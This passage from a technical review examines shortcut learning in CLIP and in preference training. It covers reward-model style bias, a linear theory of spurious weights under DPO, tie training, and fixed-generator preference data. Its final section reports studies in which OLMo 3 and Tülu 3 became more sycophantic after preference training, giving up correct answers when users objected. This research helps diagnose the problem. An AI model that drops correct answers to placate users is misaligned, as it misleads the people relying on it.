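| Training | CLIP, fine-tuned | VSE++, from scratch |
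|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 543.5 | 409.0 |
| Pairs with numbers | 436.2 | 3.4 |
| Pairs with numbers, plus latent target decoding | 463.6 | 274.6 |
| Pairs with numbers, plus implicit feature modification | 495.2 | 3.2 |

VSE++ learned nothing useful besides the numbers, although the original images and captions were still there. Adding numbers to only the images or only the captions did little or no harm, so the numbers did not obscure the content. They became a shortcut only when they helped match images with captions. Implicit feature modification helped CLIP but not VSE++, possibly because CLIP already had other features it could use. Latent target decoding helped both models, but neither method restored the original performance.

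The CLIP result is more relevant to preference training, which also starts from a capable model. After fine-tuning on the numbered pairs, CLIP scored lower than it had before, so starting from a capable model did not prevent the decline. Because retrieval depends on overall similarity, the test can't show whether CLIP lost its earlier features or only gave the numbers more weight. A unique number for every image is also a much stronger cue than most real datasets contain.

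### CLIP and backgrounds

Backgrounds are a more realistic shortcut. Photographs of polar bears, for example, usually contain snow. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a test set of about 13,000 photographs of 45 kinds of animal. Each kind appears against two backgrounds, one on which a particular CLIP model did well and one on which it did badly. That model recognised 98 per cent of polar bears on snow but 71 per cent on grass, and 88 per cent of vultures against the sky but 42 per cent in trees.

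The table compares that CLIP model with other models, all choosing among 1,000 ImageNet categories. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Model | Training data | Easy backgrounds | Hard backgrounds | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, used to select the photographs | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's | 73.1 | 56.6 | 16.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, larger | OpenAI's | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 |
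| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp, filtered for quality | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |
| Supervised ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 |

Larger encoders and cleaner data reduced the drop, but adding more data alone did not reliably do so. Wang and colleagues also conclude that supervised ImageNet models are more robust to these backgrounds than CLIP. But the comparison favours the supervised models because Wang and colleagues chose the photographs based on a CLIP model's mistakes, and the supervised models had trained on exactly the categories in the test.

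*From What to How* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion using a different set of misleading images. CLIP resisted spurious visual cues better than linear classifiers did, but it had more trouble with ambiguous words such as "crane" and with text inside images. Larger CLIP models again did better. The kind of training that looks more robust evidently depends on which models' mistakes are in the test set.

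Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the loss more directly in a controlled experiment. They fine-tuned CLIP on images of nine kinds of object, each paired with a particular colour 80 per cent of the time, and then tested it with other colours. CLIP's contrastive loss made the model no more robust than ordinary supervised training did, even when the captions named the background colour. Reliance on easy cues is therefore not unique to contrastive learning, and using a different loss would not necessarily prevent it in a preference method.

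The photographs in CounterAnimal may differ in more than their backgrounds, since a vulture in a tree has a different pose from one in flight. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) isolates the effect of the background by placing 33 kinds of object against the same range of scenes. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) instead removed the background, using a segmentation model to cut out each object before passing it to the encoder. Accuracy rose on all five test sets, including CounterAnimal. In one version they used the correct label to choose the cut-out, which shows how much the encoder could recognise but would not be possible in practice.

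These gains required no retraining, so the encoders must already have represented the objects. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) likewise concludes that CLIP has learned both object features and shortcuts but often decides by context. When choosing between spiders and crabs, CLIP correctly identified spiders on a beach only 42 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) made CLIP less dependent on backgrounds by switching off singular vectors of its weight matrices that a language model had rated as strongly related to background or location. The model rated 4,096 vectors from the last four layers.

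CLIP's reliance on backgrounds therefore differs from the suppression in the random-bit experiments, where the encoder never learned about the objects. A language model that can recognise a correct answer but has learned to favour bullet points would be more like CLIP, and reweighting its existing features might be enough to correct this preference.

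## Shortcut features in preference data

Reward models often score a wrong answer in an elaborate style above a correct answer in a plain style, even when they would score the correct answer higher if the styles matched. This fault resembles CLIP's reliance on image backgrounds.

### Length, formatting and agreement

RM-Bench, a test for reward models, varies the style of answers separately from their correctness. The correct answer has more detail or formatting than the wrong one in easy comparisons, the same style in normal comparisons, and less detail or formatting in hard comparisons. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) compares twelve existing reward models with PRISM, the paper's own method for reducing several shortcuts at once. Nine of the twelve scored below 50 per cent on the hard comparisons, which is worse than chance.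 The table gives the accuracy of PRISM and three of the existing models, in per cent.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Effect of style relative to correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6 | 67.1 | 34.9 | 1.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 1.1 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 | 0.9 |
| PRISM (Llama 3.1 8B) | 90.6 | 76.3 | 46.9 | 1.1 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the easy and hard scores, converted to log-odds. Half the sum of the two log-odds estimates the effect of correctness, and half their difference estimates the effect of style. For RM-Mistral-7B, these effects are 0.71 and 1.34. With style equal, a correctness effect of 0.71 would give an accuracy of 67 per cent, which is the model's score on the normal comparisons.

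Ye and colleagues also trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model and compared its scores with the length, tone and sycophancy of the answers. The scores correlated strongly with length and more weakly with tone and sycophancy. These correlations are weaker evidence of bias than the hard comparisons, because longer answers may be better on average.

PRISM adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss. One requires a slightly larger margin when the two answers are similar in length, tone and other listed properties, since these shortcuts then cannot explain the choice. The other penalises any correlation between the reward and these properties within a training batch. PRISM's scores were almost uncorrelated with length, tone and sycophancy, yet its accuracy fell by 43.7 points from easy to hard comparisons, slightly more than Skywork's 42.4. These results are compatible because the correlation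 pools answers to many prompts, while accuracy depends on two answers to the same prompt. The models also had different training data, so the table does not isolate the effect of PRISM's loss.

Language models trained on preferences show similar behaviors. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., 2026) cites earlier studies that found excessive length, agreement with the user's beliefs and overuse of numbered lists after RLHF or DPO. It also proposes a theory of how a preference loss produces such behaviors.

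### How a preference loss learns a spurious weight

The theory describes each answer by a list of numerical features, $\phi(x,y)$. Causal features determine how good the answer is. Spurious features, such as length, may go along with quality in the training data but should not affect the model's choice. The language model is log-linear, which means that it assigns each answer a probability

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\theta \cdot \phi(x,y)\big)$$

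where $\theta$ holds one weight per feature. If the reference model has the same form, the DPO loss depends only on how far the weights have moved from the reference model's. Let $\theta$ stand for that change from here on, and let $d$ be the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's. The loss for a pair is then $-\log\sigma(\beta\,\theta\cdot d)$, which is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences.

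The exact optimum has no simple formula, so Moya and colleagues assume small margins and replace the logistic curve with a straight line. The average gradient becomes

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\theta, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[d], \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[d\,d^{\top}]$$

Here $\mu$ holds the average feature differences and $\Sigma$ the average products of pairs of differences. When the averages are small, $\Sigma$ is nearly the covariance matrix. The gradient is zero when

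$$\Sigma\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

With one causal feature (c) and one spurious feature (s), each with a variance of 1, and a covariance of $\rho$ between them, the spurious weight is

$$\beta\theta_s = \frac{2\,(\mu_s - \rho\,\mu_c)}{1-\rho^2}$$

In the formula, a spurious feature can gain weight in two ways. The first, mean spurious bias, depends on $\mu_s$, the average excess of the spurious feature in chosen answers. The second, correlation leakage, depends on $\rho$ and can give the feature weight even if chosen and rejected answers have equal amounts of it on average.

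Suppose $\rho = 0.4$ and $\mu = (0.05, 0.03)$, with the causal feature listed first. Then $\beta\theta$ is about (0.090, 0.024). Mean bias contributes +0.071 to the spurious weight and leakage contributes −0.048. With these weights, 3.8 extra units of the spurious feature offset the loss of one unit of the causal feature.

Because of the negative sign, leakage lowers the spurious feature's weight when the covariance is positive, although the word suggests that the feature picks up some of the causal feature's positive weight. If $\mu_s$ were zero, the spurious weight would be −0.048 and the model would penalize the spurious feature. Chosen answers have more of the causal feature, so they should also have more of anything that correlates positively with it. If they have no more of the spurious feature, then among answers of equal quality, the chosen ones tend to have less of it.

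More data from the same source does not change these weights, since $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are averages over that source. A larger sample only estimates them more precisely, so the weight on the spurious feature in this example converges to 0.024 instead of zero. Moya and colleagues split the loss of performance in deployment into an estimation error, which shrinks as the dataset grows, and an error from the change in the data, which does not. If the average spurious difference changes from 0.03 to −0.03 after training, the average margin in the example falls from 0.0052 to 0.0038. Even if the difference only drops to zero on average, the feature still adds noise to every comparison.

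The same equations apply to a linear Bradley-Terry reward model, which is the special case with $\beta = 1$ and no reference model. They are the equations of logistic regression, so they don't depend on anything specific to language models or DPO.

### When the two routes cancel

Moya and colleagues prove that the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero if either $\mu_s$ or the covariance is nonzero. But the weight is exactly zero when $\mu_s = \rho\,\mu_c$. In the example, this happens at $\mu_s = 0.02$, where $\beta\theta = (0.1, 0)$.

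This case is important because it is what a good judge produces. Draw two answers at random and let $D_c$ and $D_s$ be their feature differences before anyone compares them. Suppose the judge looks only at the causal feature and prefers the first answer with probability $\sigma(wD_c)$, where $w$ is small. Subtracting the rejected answer from the chosen one reverses the sign of both differences whenever the second answer wins. Averaging over the judge's choices gives

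$$\mu_c \approx \frac{w}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[D_c^2] \qquad\qquad \mu_s \approx \frac{w}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[D_c D_s]$$

Reversing both signs leaves squares and products unchanged, so $\Sigma$ is the same before and after labelling. With $w = 0.1$, the averages are 0.05 and 0.02, and the spurious weight is zero. The result also holds for large margins under the exact logistic loss. That loss is lowest when the model predicts the judge's true probabilities, and a model with no spurious weight can match them exactly.

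"Generically" therefore means for all values of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ except a set with zero volume. The proof allows for these exceptions, in which exact cancellation gives a zero weight. Cancellation would almost never occur if $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ were random, but it does occur when a judge follows the Bradley-Terry model and considers only quality. The theorem thus implies that DPO learns a length shortcut when chosen answers are longer, or shorter, than their quality alone would explain, not whenever length correlates with quality.

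Several common conditions break the cancellation. The table gives the resulting weights when the judge's weight on the causal feature is about 0.1.

| Condition | Average differences (c, s) | Learned weights $\beta\theta$ (c, s) |
|---|---|---|
| The judge uses only the causal feature | (0.05, 0.02) | (0.100, 0) |
| The judge also gives the spurious feature a weight of 0.024 | (0.05, 0.03) | (0.090, 0.024) |
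| The model detects the causal feature with noise of variance 1 | (0.05, 0.02) | (0.046, 0.022) |
| Training stops when the spurious weight is at its peak | (0.05, 0.02) | (0.062, 0.015) |
| The two features always change together | (0.05, 0.05) | (0.050, 0.050) |

The second row is the original example. A judge with weights of 0.090 and 0.024 would produce exactly those averages, and DPO recovers the judge's weights, so the spurious weight accurately reproduces the judge's bias. Datasets whose chosen and rejected answers come from different models can have any combination of averages, because no judge's choices determine them.

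Noise in the model's measure of correctness is probably the most relevant condition for language models, because correctness is harder to detect than length. When that measure is rough, length adds information about which answer is better. The best prediction then uses both, so the model will learn a shortcut even if the judge is perfect.

Moya and colleagues tested a small neural network under this condition, although they do not describe it that way. A hidden quality score determined the preferences. The causal features measured this score with a noise level of 1, while one spurious feature measured it with a noise level of only 0.15. After training on ordinary pairs, the network was right in about 25 per cent of comparisons when the spurious correlation reversed, and this did not improve as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. The result supports the claim about more data,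 but the shortcut was a much cleaner signal of quality than the causal features.

Early stopping prevents the cancellation because the first update depends only on $\mu$. If the judge uses only the causal feature, the spurious weight at first grows along with the causal weight, then shrinks as the causal weight becomes large enough to explain the preferences. Preference training often makes just one or a few passes over the data, so it may stop before the spurious weight has disappeared.

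This pattern appears in one of the paper's linear simulations, where the judge used only causal features. The spurious weights overshot, then drifted down over 15,000 updates, but ended above the predicted values. Moya and colleagues attribute the gap to margins too large for the straight-line approximation. It is at least as plausible that the weights were still falling towards zero when the simulation ended, since the exact optimum for such a judge has no spurious weight, whatever the margins.

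In another simulation, the labels also depended only on causal features, yet accuracy stayed just below chance after the spurious features changed sign, even with 50,000 training pairs. This result is harder to explain because the sign change should make no difference at the optimum for such labels. The simulation limits the length of the weight vector, which could leave some weight on the spurious features, but that alone seems unlikely to push accuracy below chance.

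The last row of the table describes data that cannot separate the two features. Only the sum of their weights affects the loss, so gradient descent from zero divides the weight equally between them. In the paper's small reward-model demonstration, the spurious feature never varies independently of one causal feature, so its spurious weight persists for the same reason. A judge that uses only the causal feature can also produce a spurious weight if the judge departs from the Bradley-Terry model and the relation between the two features is curved.

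### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties to the data, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in features that should not matter. A coin toss decides which answer counts as chosen, and the DPO loss stays the same. If the model gives a tie a margin of $m$, its average loss over the two possible labels is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

The expected loss is lowest at $m = 0$, where it is 0.693. At a margin of 2 it is 1.127, because a label that contradicts the model raises the loss more than a label that agrees lowers it. The two responses have equal causal features, so training can reduce the margin only by reducing the spurious weights.

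In the linear theory, random labels make the average feature difference of the ties zero. The ties therefore only dilute $\mu$, but they add to the spurious part of $\Sigma$. Training on one tie for every ordinary pair, with a spurious variance of 1 among the ties, has the same effect as raising the spurious variance from 1 to 2. In the original example, the spurious weight falls from 0.024 to 0.011 and the causal weight rises slightly, from 0.090 to 0.096. It then takes 8.8 units of the spurious feature, instead of 3.8, to make up for one unit of quality.

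Fewer ties can have the same effect if their spurious differences are larger. One tie for every four ordinary pairs is enough if these differences are twice as large, because their variance is then four times as large. With several spurious features, badly chosen ties could in principle increase the overall reliance on those features, so the general theorem includes an assumption that rules this out.

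Ties have an advantage over PRISM's correlation penalty because they push the reward model's weight on length towards zero. In the example, a reward that depended only on the causal feature would still have a correlation of 0.4 with the spurious one. To remove that correlation, the reward model would need a weight of −0.4 on the spurious feature for each unit of weight on the causal one. It would then penalise the longer of two equally good answers.

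Ties can also reduce reliance on features that nobody has identified, as long as some of the tied answers differ in them. But someone has to establish that the answers are equally good. The biased judge from the earlier table, with weights of 0.090 on quality and 0.024 on the spurious feature, scores two answers equally when one is worse by one unit of quality but has 3.8 more units of the spurious feature. A model that has copied the judge's weights already gives such a pair a margin of zero, so training on that tie leaves the bias unchanged.

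The main language-model experiment used an artificial task in which Llama 3.2 1B Instruct chose between two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and relevant amenities determined which hotel was better. Seven other attributes, including the street number, the age of the building and the size of the lobby, correlated almost perfectly with quality in the training data. Moya and colleagues trained the model with DPO on 5,000 ordinary pairs, either alone or with added ties that made up 30 per cent of the enlarged dataset. In the high-contrast ties, one hotel had the best spurious attributes and the other the worst. In the low-contrast ties, these attributes followed the small remaining difference in quality. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

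| Training data | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92.3 | 74.0 | 64.2 |
| Plus low-contrast ties | 91.2 | 81.9 | 76.9 |
| Plus high-contrast ties | 92.4 | 82.9 | 86.7 |

The ties improved robustness and left accuracy on the original distribution almost unchanged. Both kinds of tie added the same number of examples, so the amount of data cannot explain the larger gain from high-contrast ties. A model that ignored the spurious attributes would have about the same accuracy in every column, so the models trained with ties probably still relied on them somewhat. It is unclear why the model with high-contrast ties did better when the correlation was reversed than when it was absent. Under the linear theory, a model that still favoured the spurious attributes would do worse when the correlation was reversed.

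In a separate series of runs, accuracy under reversed correlation rose from 64.1 per cent with no ties to 86.4 per cent when half of the data were ties. The first 10 per cent of ties produced about half of that gain (11.4 of 22.3 points). The results also varied less between random seeds when there were more ties.

The experiment favours tie training because the designers knew the quality of every hotel and could set the spurious attributes at will. In real preference data, a longer answer often contains more information, and its length is hard to change without changing its quality.

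### Choosing which ties to use

Some ties are much more useful than others. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, calculate how much a single tie should reduce a log-linear model's reliance on spurious features. Averaged over the two labels, the gradient from a tie with spurious difference $d_s$ and margin $m$ is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right) d_s$$

If the model already scores two tied answers equally, the gradient is zero and the tie has no effect. If it scores one much higher than the other, the tie produces a strong correction. How much the tie reduces the model's reliance on the shortcut feature also depends on the direction of the correction and on how the model's other weights adjust, and some ties can increase that reliance.

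Computing the full effect requires the curvature of the loss and a measure of spurious reliance, whereas computing margins requires only the answers' log-probabilities under the trained and reference models. If the ties' spurious differences follow a normal distribution with the same shape as in the training data, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$, where $m$ is its margin. The expected benefit is then about 76 times as large for a tie with a margin of 2 as for one with a margin of 0.2. A selection rule that needs less computation is therefore to train an ordinary DPO model first, measure its margins on all candidate ties and keep the ties with the largest absolute margins.

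In the linear simulations, 100 ties chosen this way improved accuracy as much as about 300 chosen at random. Moya and colleagues then tested the rule on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, using a version of the hotel task and a second task built from pairs in a safety dataset. In the second task, the safe answer always won, and they inserted emojis so that it usually had more of them than the other answer in training and fewer in the test. They made each tie by altering the winning answer, either replacing the hotel's spurious attributes or deleting the emojis. The table gives accuracy with the spurious correlation reversed, after training on the ordinary pairs and 500 ties.

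| Task | Random ties (%) | Ties with the largest margins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6 | 92.1 |
| Emojis | 59.3 | 68.4 |

The margin rule worked about as well as the more compute-intensive calculation on hotels, and better on emojis. Its advantage over random selection shrank as the selected set approached the size of the whole pool.

Making ties by editing an answer works well for emojis, which are easy to remove without changing the advice. It is much harder for agreement with the user, since removing the agreement may change the substance of the answer. The method also assumes that the edit preserves quality. If the edit makes the answer worse, a large margin can reflect a real difference in quality, and the rule would select that faulty tie.

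### Preference training compared with supervised fine-tuning

Evidence is mixed on whether the pairwise loss is the main cause of shortcuts, in which case SFT should be more robust than DPO. In synthetic tests from 2025, models trained with SFT, DPO or KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which learns from individual answers marked good or bad) often got worse as spurious correlation in the training data rose from 10 to 90 per cent. DPO and KTO were relatively robust in some mathematical reasoning tasks. SFT did better in complex tasks that depended on a long context, such as answering questions from documents.

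These results agree with the linear theory, in which the data source matters more than the use of pairs, and with the CLIP experiment in which contrastive training was no more robust than supervised training. SFT can teach a model a shortcut that appears in its example answers, whereas a preference loss can cancel a stylistic feature that appears equally in chosen and rejected answers.

*Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (Mahesh, 2025) tested whether training could teach Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to combine two traits when describing people in various occupations. Each description had to include at least one word for assertiveness, such as "ambitious", and one for warmth, such as "caring". SFT used 750 sentences with both traits, while DPO used 750 pairs in which the chosen sentence had both and the rejected one was unbalanced. SFT did far better than DPO on test prompts that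 did not mention the requirement.

| Traits in the output | SFT (%) | DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 99.87 | 4.5 |
| Only assertiveness | 0.01 | 18.4 |
| Only warmth | 0.10 | 10.9 |
| Neither | 0.03 | 66.3 |

Pairwise preferences can express a requirement for both traits. If every chosen sentence has both and no rejected sentence does, the best reward function scores sentences with both highest. Mahesh's conclusion that pairwise preferences cannot express this requirement is therefore too strong. The claim that DPO learned the traits separately is also too strong, since two-thirds of its outputs had neither.

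Gaps in the comparisons are a more likely explanation. The paper's example of a rejected sentence contains several words for assertiveness and none for warmth. If the other rejected sentences also showed only one trait, the comparisons included no sentences with neither trait and so didn't train the model to avoid them. The DPO run also used a quarter of the SFT run's learning rate and started without SFT on the task. The experiment is a good reason to do SFT first when every answer must meet a fixed requirement, but it doesn't show that one learned trait suppressed the other.

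### Whether preference training suppresses features

None of the preference-training experiments in this section tested for feature suppression in the model's representations. They measured choices, which cannot show whether the model has lost a feature or only gives more weight to another.

A shortcut in preference data could plausibly suppress other features, at least partially. If it has a large average gap between chosen and rejected answers, as in the bullet-point example, it gains weight first. Theorists call the degree of separation between the two groups preference distinguishability. As the shortcut widens the margins, it leaves less gradient for learning the other features, much as the random bits did in encoders.

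Suppose a shortcut points to the chosen answer in 99 per cent of pairs, and training on it gives those pairs a margin of 4 and the rest a margin of −4. The loss initially weights every pair by 0.5, but it now weights the 99 per cent by 0.018 and the exceptions by 0.982. The average weight is about 0.028, so a feature that would help equally on all pairs gets a gradient about 18 times smaller than at the start. Learning slows but does not stop, and the exceptions provide about a third of the remaining gradient.

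The shrinking gradient slows a language model's learning of new features, but it does not erase a representation of correctness that the model may already have from pretraining. In the hotel experiment, a model trained with DPO on ordinary pairs still chose the better hotel 64 per cent of the time when the spurious attributes favoured the worse one. It must therefore have kept using at least some of the causal attributes, even though the spurious correlation was far stronger than it would be in most real datasets.

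The recovery after tie training does not show whether the first DPO model had kept the information needed to choose well, because the reported tie-trained models started again from the original Llama model. A direct test would train copies of one model on pairs with and without a shortcut, then fit linear probes for correctness to their hidden states. If the probe did worse only after training with the shortcut, that would be evidence of suppression. If it did equally well in both copies but the shortcut-trained model chose badly, the problem would be how the model weighs its features, as it seems to be in CLIP.

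## Preference pairs made by two fixed models

Preference data can contain shortcuts that nobody has thought of, as well as ones that people can name and measure, such as length, emojis and flattery. Unknown shortcuts are likely in fixed-generator pairs, a popular kind of preference data in which one model always writes the chosen answer and another always writes the rejected one. Any consistent difference between the two models' writing then helps to predict the label.

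### The delta-learning recipe

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposed the judge-free recipe that the OLMo 3 team later used. The two models come from the same family, and the larger one always writes the chosen answer. The hypothesis is that the quality gap between the two answers (the delta) matters more than the quality of either, so two weak models can improve a stronger one.

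They tested this on Tülu 3 8B, whose original preference data relied on much larger models and on GPT-4o ratings that cost about $10,000. They kept the prompts and the starting model, but took the chosen answers from Qwen 2.5 3B and the rejected ones from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The average score over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. When GPT-4o rated the new pairs, it favoured the larger model's answer 80.5 per cent of the time.

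In a smaller experiment, DPO learned the direction of a difference between answers and went far beyond the level in the chosen ones. Llama 3.2 3B used 5.9 bold headings per answer on average. SFT on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO raised it to 81 when the chosen answer in each pair had three headings and the rejected one had two. The model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the labels lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged. Geng and colleagues used headings as a stand-in for quality, but the result is just as relevant to unwanted habits.

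Their theory explains when the direction is a good one. They study a simple linear classifier, in which a model is a vector and its accuracy depends on its cosine with the true vector. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_C$ and $\alpha_R$ be these cosines for the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher, and let $e_0$, $e_C$ and $e_R$ be their errors, the parts of their unit-length vectors perpendicular to the truth. A small step towards the stronger teacher and away from the weaker one improves the student if

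$$(\alpha_C-\alpha_R)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\; e_0\cdot(e_C-e_R)$$

The left side is the useful signal, and the right side is how much the step amplifies mistakes the student already makes. In a high-dimensional space, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular, so the right side is usually tiny and even two poor teachers help the student.

However, language models learn from similar text, so they may share errors. If the student has a cosine of 0.8 with the truth and the teachers have 0.6 and 0.4, the left side is 0.072. If the weaker teacher's errors are perpendicular to the student's, a cosine of only 0.19 between the student's errors and the stronger teacher's cancels the gain.

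### How well a single habit predicts the label

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculated how useful a habit is as a cue. Imagine a classifier that sees only whether each answer has some feature. It picks the answer with the feature as the chosen one, and tosses a coin if both or neither have it. If the chosen model uses the feature at a rate $p_C$, the rejected model uses it at a rate $p_R$, and the two write independently, the classifier's accuracy is

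$$p_C(1-p_R)+\tfrac{1}{2}\big[p_C\,p_R+(1-p_C)(1-p_R)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}(p_C-p_R)$$

When the rejected model uses the feature more, the classifier can reverse its guess, so in general its accuracy is $\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}|p_C-p_R|$. This gives 75 per cent for the earlier bullet-point example, with rates of 80 and 30 per cent, but only 60 per cent for correctness, with rates of 70 and 50 per cent. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not change these figures.

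Weak cues can also be strong in combination. Suppose two models differ in 50 independent habits, each of which appears in 60 per cent of one model's answers and 40 per cent of the other's. Any one habit identifies the chosen answer 60 per cent of the time, but comparing how many of the 50 appear in each answer identifies it about 98 per cent of the time. A reader comparing two answers would probably not notice any of these habits, but a preference loss uses all of them, because its optimum is the log of the density ratio.

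When the pairs come from a pool of generators, the gap in the formula is the average of the gaps in the individual pairs, so gaps with opposite signs cancel. If the model that uses more bullets wrote the chosen answer in half of the pairs and the rejected answer in the other half, bullets would not predict which answer was chosen. If it wrote the chosen answer in three-quarters of the pairs, the average gap would be 25 points and the accuracy 62.5 per cent.

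Curci and colleagues point out two limits to this remedy. The gaps must cancel within each kind of prompt, because a model can learn one shortcut for mathematics and the opposite one for code. A larger pool of models also will not remove the gap in length if stronger models generally write longer answers.

They also measured the cues in real data. When Qwen3 4B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones, the chosen answer was longer in 82 per cent of answer pairs, compared with 55 per cent in a judged dataset that drew on many models. Two pairs of OLMo 2 models showed no such bias, at 48 and 44 per cent. But formatting still distinguished chosen from rejected answers for one of these model pairs. On school mathematics problems, a classifier given eleven formatting features, such as bold text and numbered lists, ranked a random chosen answer above a random rejected one 83 per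 cent of the time for that pair, and every time for another pair of models.

### One pair of generators or many

Predictable labels don't necessarily produce a worse model, so Curci and colleagues also compared benchmark scores. They took the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, in which a judge had ranked answers from many models, and regenerated all the answers with one pair of models at a time. Training on the original data raised OLMo 2 1B's average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. Training on the regenerated data changed it by an average of −0.14 points across five pairs.

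This comparison changes two things, because the original data had a judge as well as more generators. A third dataset separates them by using nine generators and no judge. Its answers count as chosen or rejected depending on the general benchmark results of the model that wrote them. The table gives the average change in score over seven benchmarks, in points.

| Model in training | Single pairs | Nine generators, no judge | Many generators and a judge |
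|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Extra generators closed between 16 and 39 per cent of the gap to the judged data for the first three models, but none of it for Mistral. Most of the improvement came from one benchmark, IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Diversity therefore seems to help, but it explains only a small part of the difference between +4.80 and −0.14.

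The evidence linking shortcuts to poor scores is also indirect. During training, models' ranking accuracy was about 27 percentage points higher on the single-pair answers than on the judged ones, without a matching gain on benchmarks. A shortcut would produce this result, but a larger or more consistent gap in quality would also make pairs easier to rank. Curci and colleagues did not remove the formatting cues and retrain, because they considered this impractical for such a varied dataset. They also had to use very low learning rates for single pairs because higher ones damaged the models, and low rates leave less room for improvement.

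These results conflict with the claim that one pair can match judged data, and it is unclear why. Geng and colleagues found a match for OLMo 2 7B as well as for Tülu 3, with average scores of 55.0 for a single pair and 54.8 for the original data. Both of their students started from SFT checkpoints. Curci and colleagues mostly trained finished chat models, many of them smaller, and did not test the pair that worked best for Geng and colleagues. Geng and colleagues also found that the size of the quality gap matters. Gains grew until the chosen answers were about 0.55 points better on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and pairing a 72-billion-parameter model with a 14- or 32-billion-parameter model from the same family made the student worse.

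The OLMo 3 team used both kinds of data in the chat model and reported "mutually complementary gains". Their first attempt at judged data with newer generators did worse than the old OLMo 2 preference data, probably because nearly all the generators were strong and their answers too similar. They got better results by including weak models in every comparison and using the worst answer as the rejected one. This widens the quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers, but also brings back some of the systematic difference between strong and weak models that pooling should reduce.

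They knew that one side effect was length, because larger models tend to write longer answers. They therefore limited the length difference between the two answers to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data, though a filter like this works only for a cue that someone has identified.

### Sycophancy in OLMo 3

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that sycophantic agreement was a side effect that nobody had filtered out. In their test, the model first answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge. The user then objects in one of 11 ways, ranging from "Are you sure?" to demands that the model admit its mistake. The rate of sycophantic agreement is the share of cases in which the model abandons its correct answer. They used 1,000 questions that all 49 models in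 the comparison had answered correctly, so that differences in knowledge could not affect the rate. This selection favours easy questions.

OLMo 3 7B gave in 12 per cent of the time after SFT and 32 per cent after DPO. The rate stayed about the same after reinforcement learning. To find the source of the increase, Blank and colleagues trained separately on the two main parts of the preference data. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced a rate of 21 per cent. Training on the pairs with Qwen3 32B as the chosen model and Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected one produced more sycophancy than training on the full mixture.

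The most informative experiment swapped the labels on these fixed-generator pairs. The rate was 35 per cent with the original labels (38.1 in the detailed results) and 0.6 per cent with the reversed ones. Both runs used the same prompts, answers, starting model and loss, so the difference must come from which model's answers counted as chosen. The model from the reversed run was also worse on MMLU, with an accuracy of 39 per cent instead of 58, partly because many of its answers were too long-winded to reach a choice within the limit.

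The effect also appeared in a second model family. Tülu 3 8B's sycophancy rate fell from 11 to 7 per cent during its original DPO stage, in which GPT-4o judged answers from many models. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the answers with ones from the two Qwen3 models, the rate rose to 27 per cent.

This effect is not unique to the DPO loss. The next table compares training methods on OLMo 3's full preference dataset. The last column gives the share of second-turn replies from which the test could not extract an answer.

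| Training | Sycophantic agreement (%) | Unreadable replies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None after SFT | 12.5 | 2 |
| Further SFT on chosen answers | 21.3 | 0 |
| DPO | 31.6 | 6 |
| APO-Zero | 32.4 | 11 |
| KTO | 33.6 | 14 |
| SimPO | 39.2 | 7 |
| IPO | 42.4 | 27 |
| ORPO | 44.1 | 0 |
| APO-Down | 44.5 | 49 |

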